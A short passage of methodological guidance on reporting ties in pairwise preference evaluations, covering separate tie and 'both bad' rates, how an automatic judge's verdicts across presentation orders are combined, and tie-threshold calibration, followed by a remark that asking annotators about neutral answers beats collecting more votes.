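If the interface has separate "tie" and "both bad" buttons, the report should give a separate rate and encoding for each. For an automatic judge, it should give the readout, the rule for combining verdicts from the two presentation orders, and the number of ties that come from verdicts that conflict between orders or from unreadable output. If the developer calibrated the ties, the report should state the threshold and identify the pairs used to choose it.

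The example entry shows that the order of X and Y is unsettled because of the neutral answers for Y and Z. Asking a sample of the annotators who gave those answers why they chose neutral would do more to settle the order than collecting another 10,000 votes.
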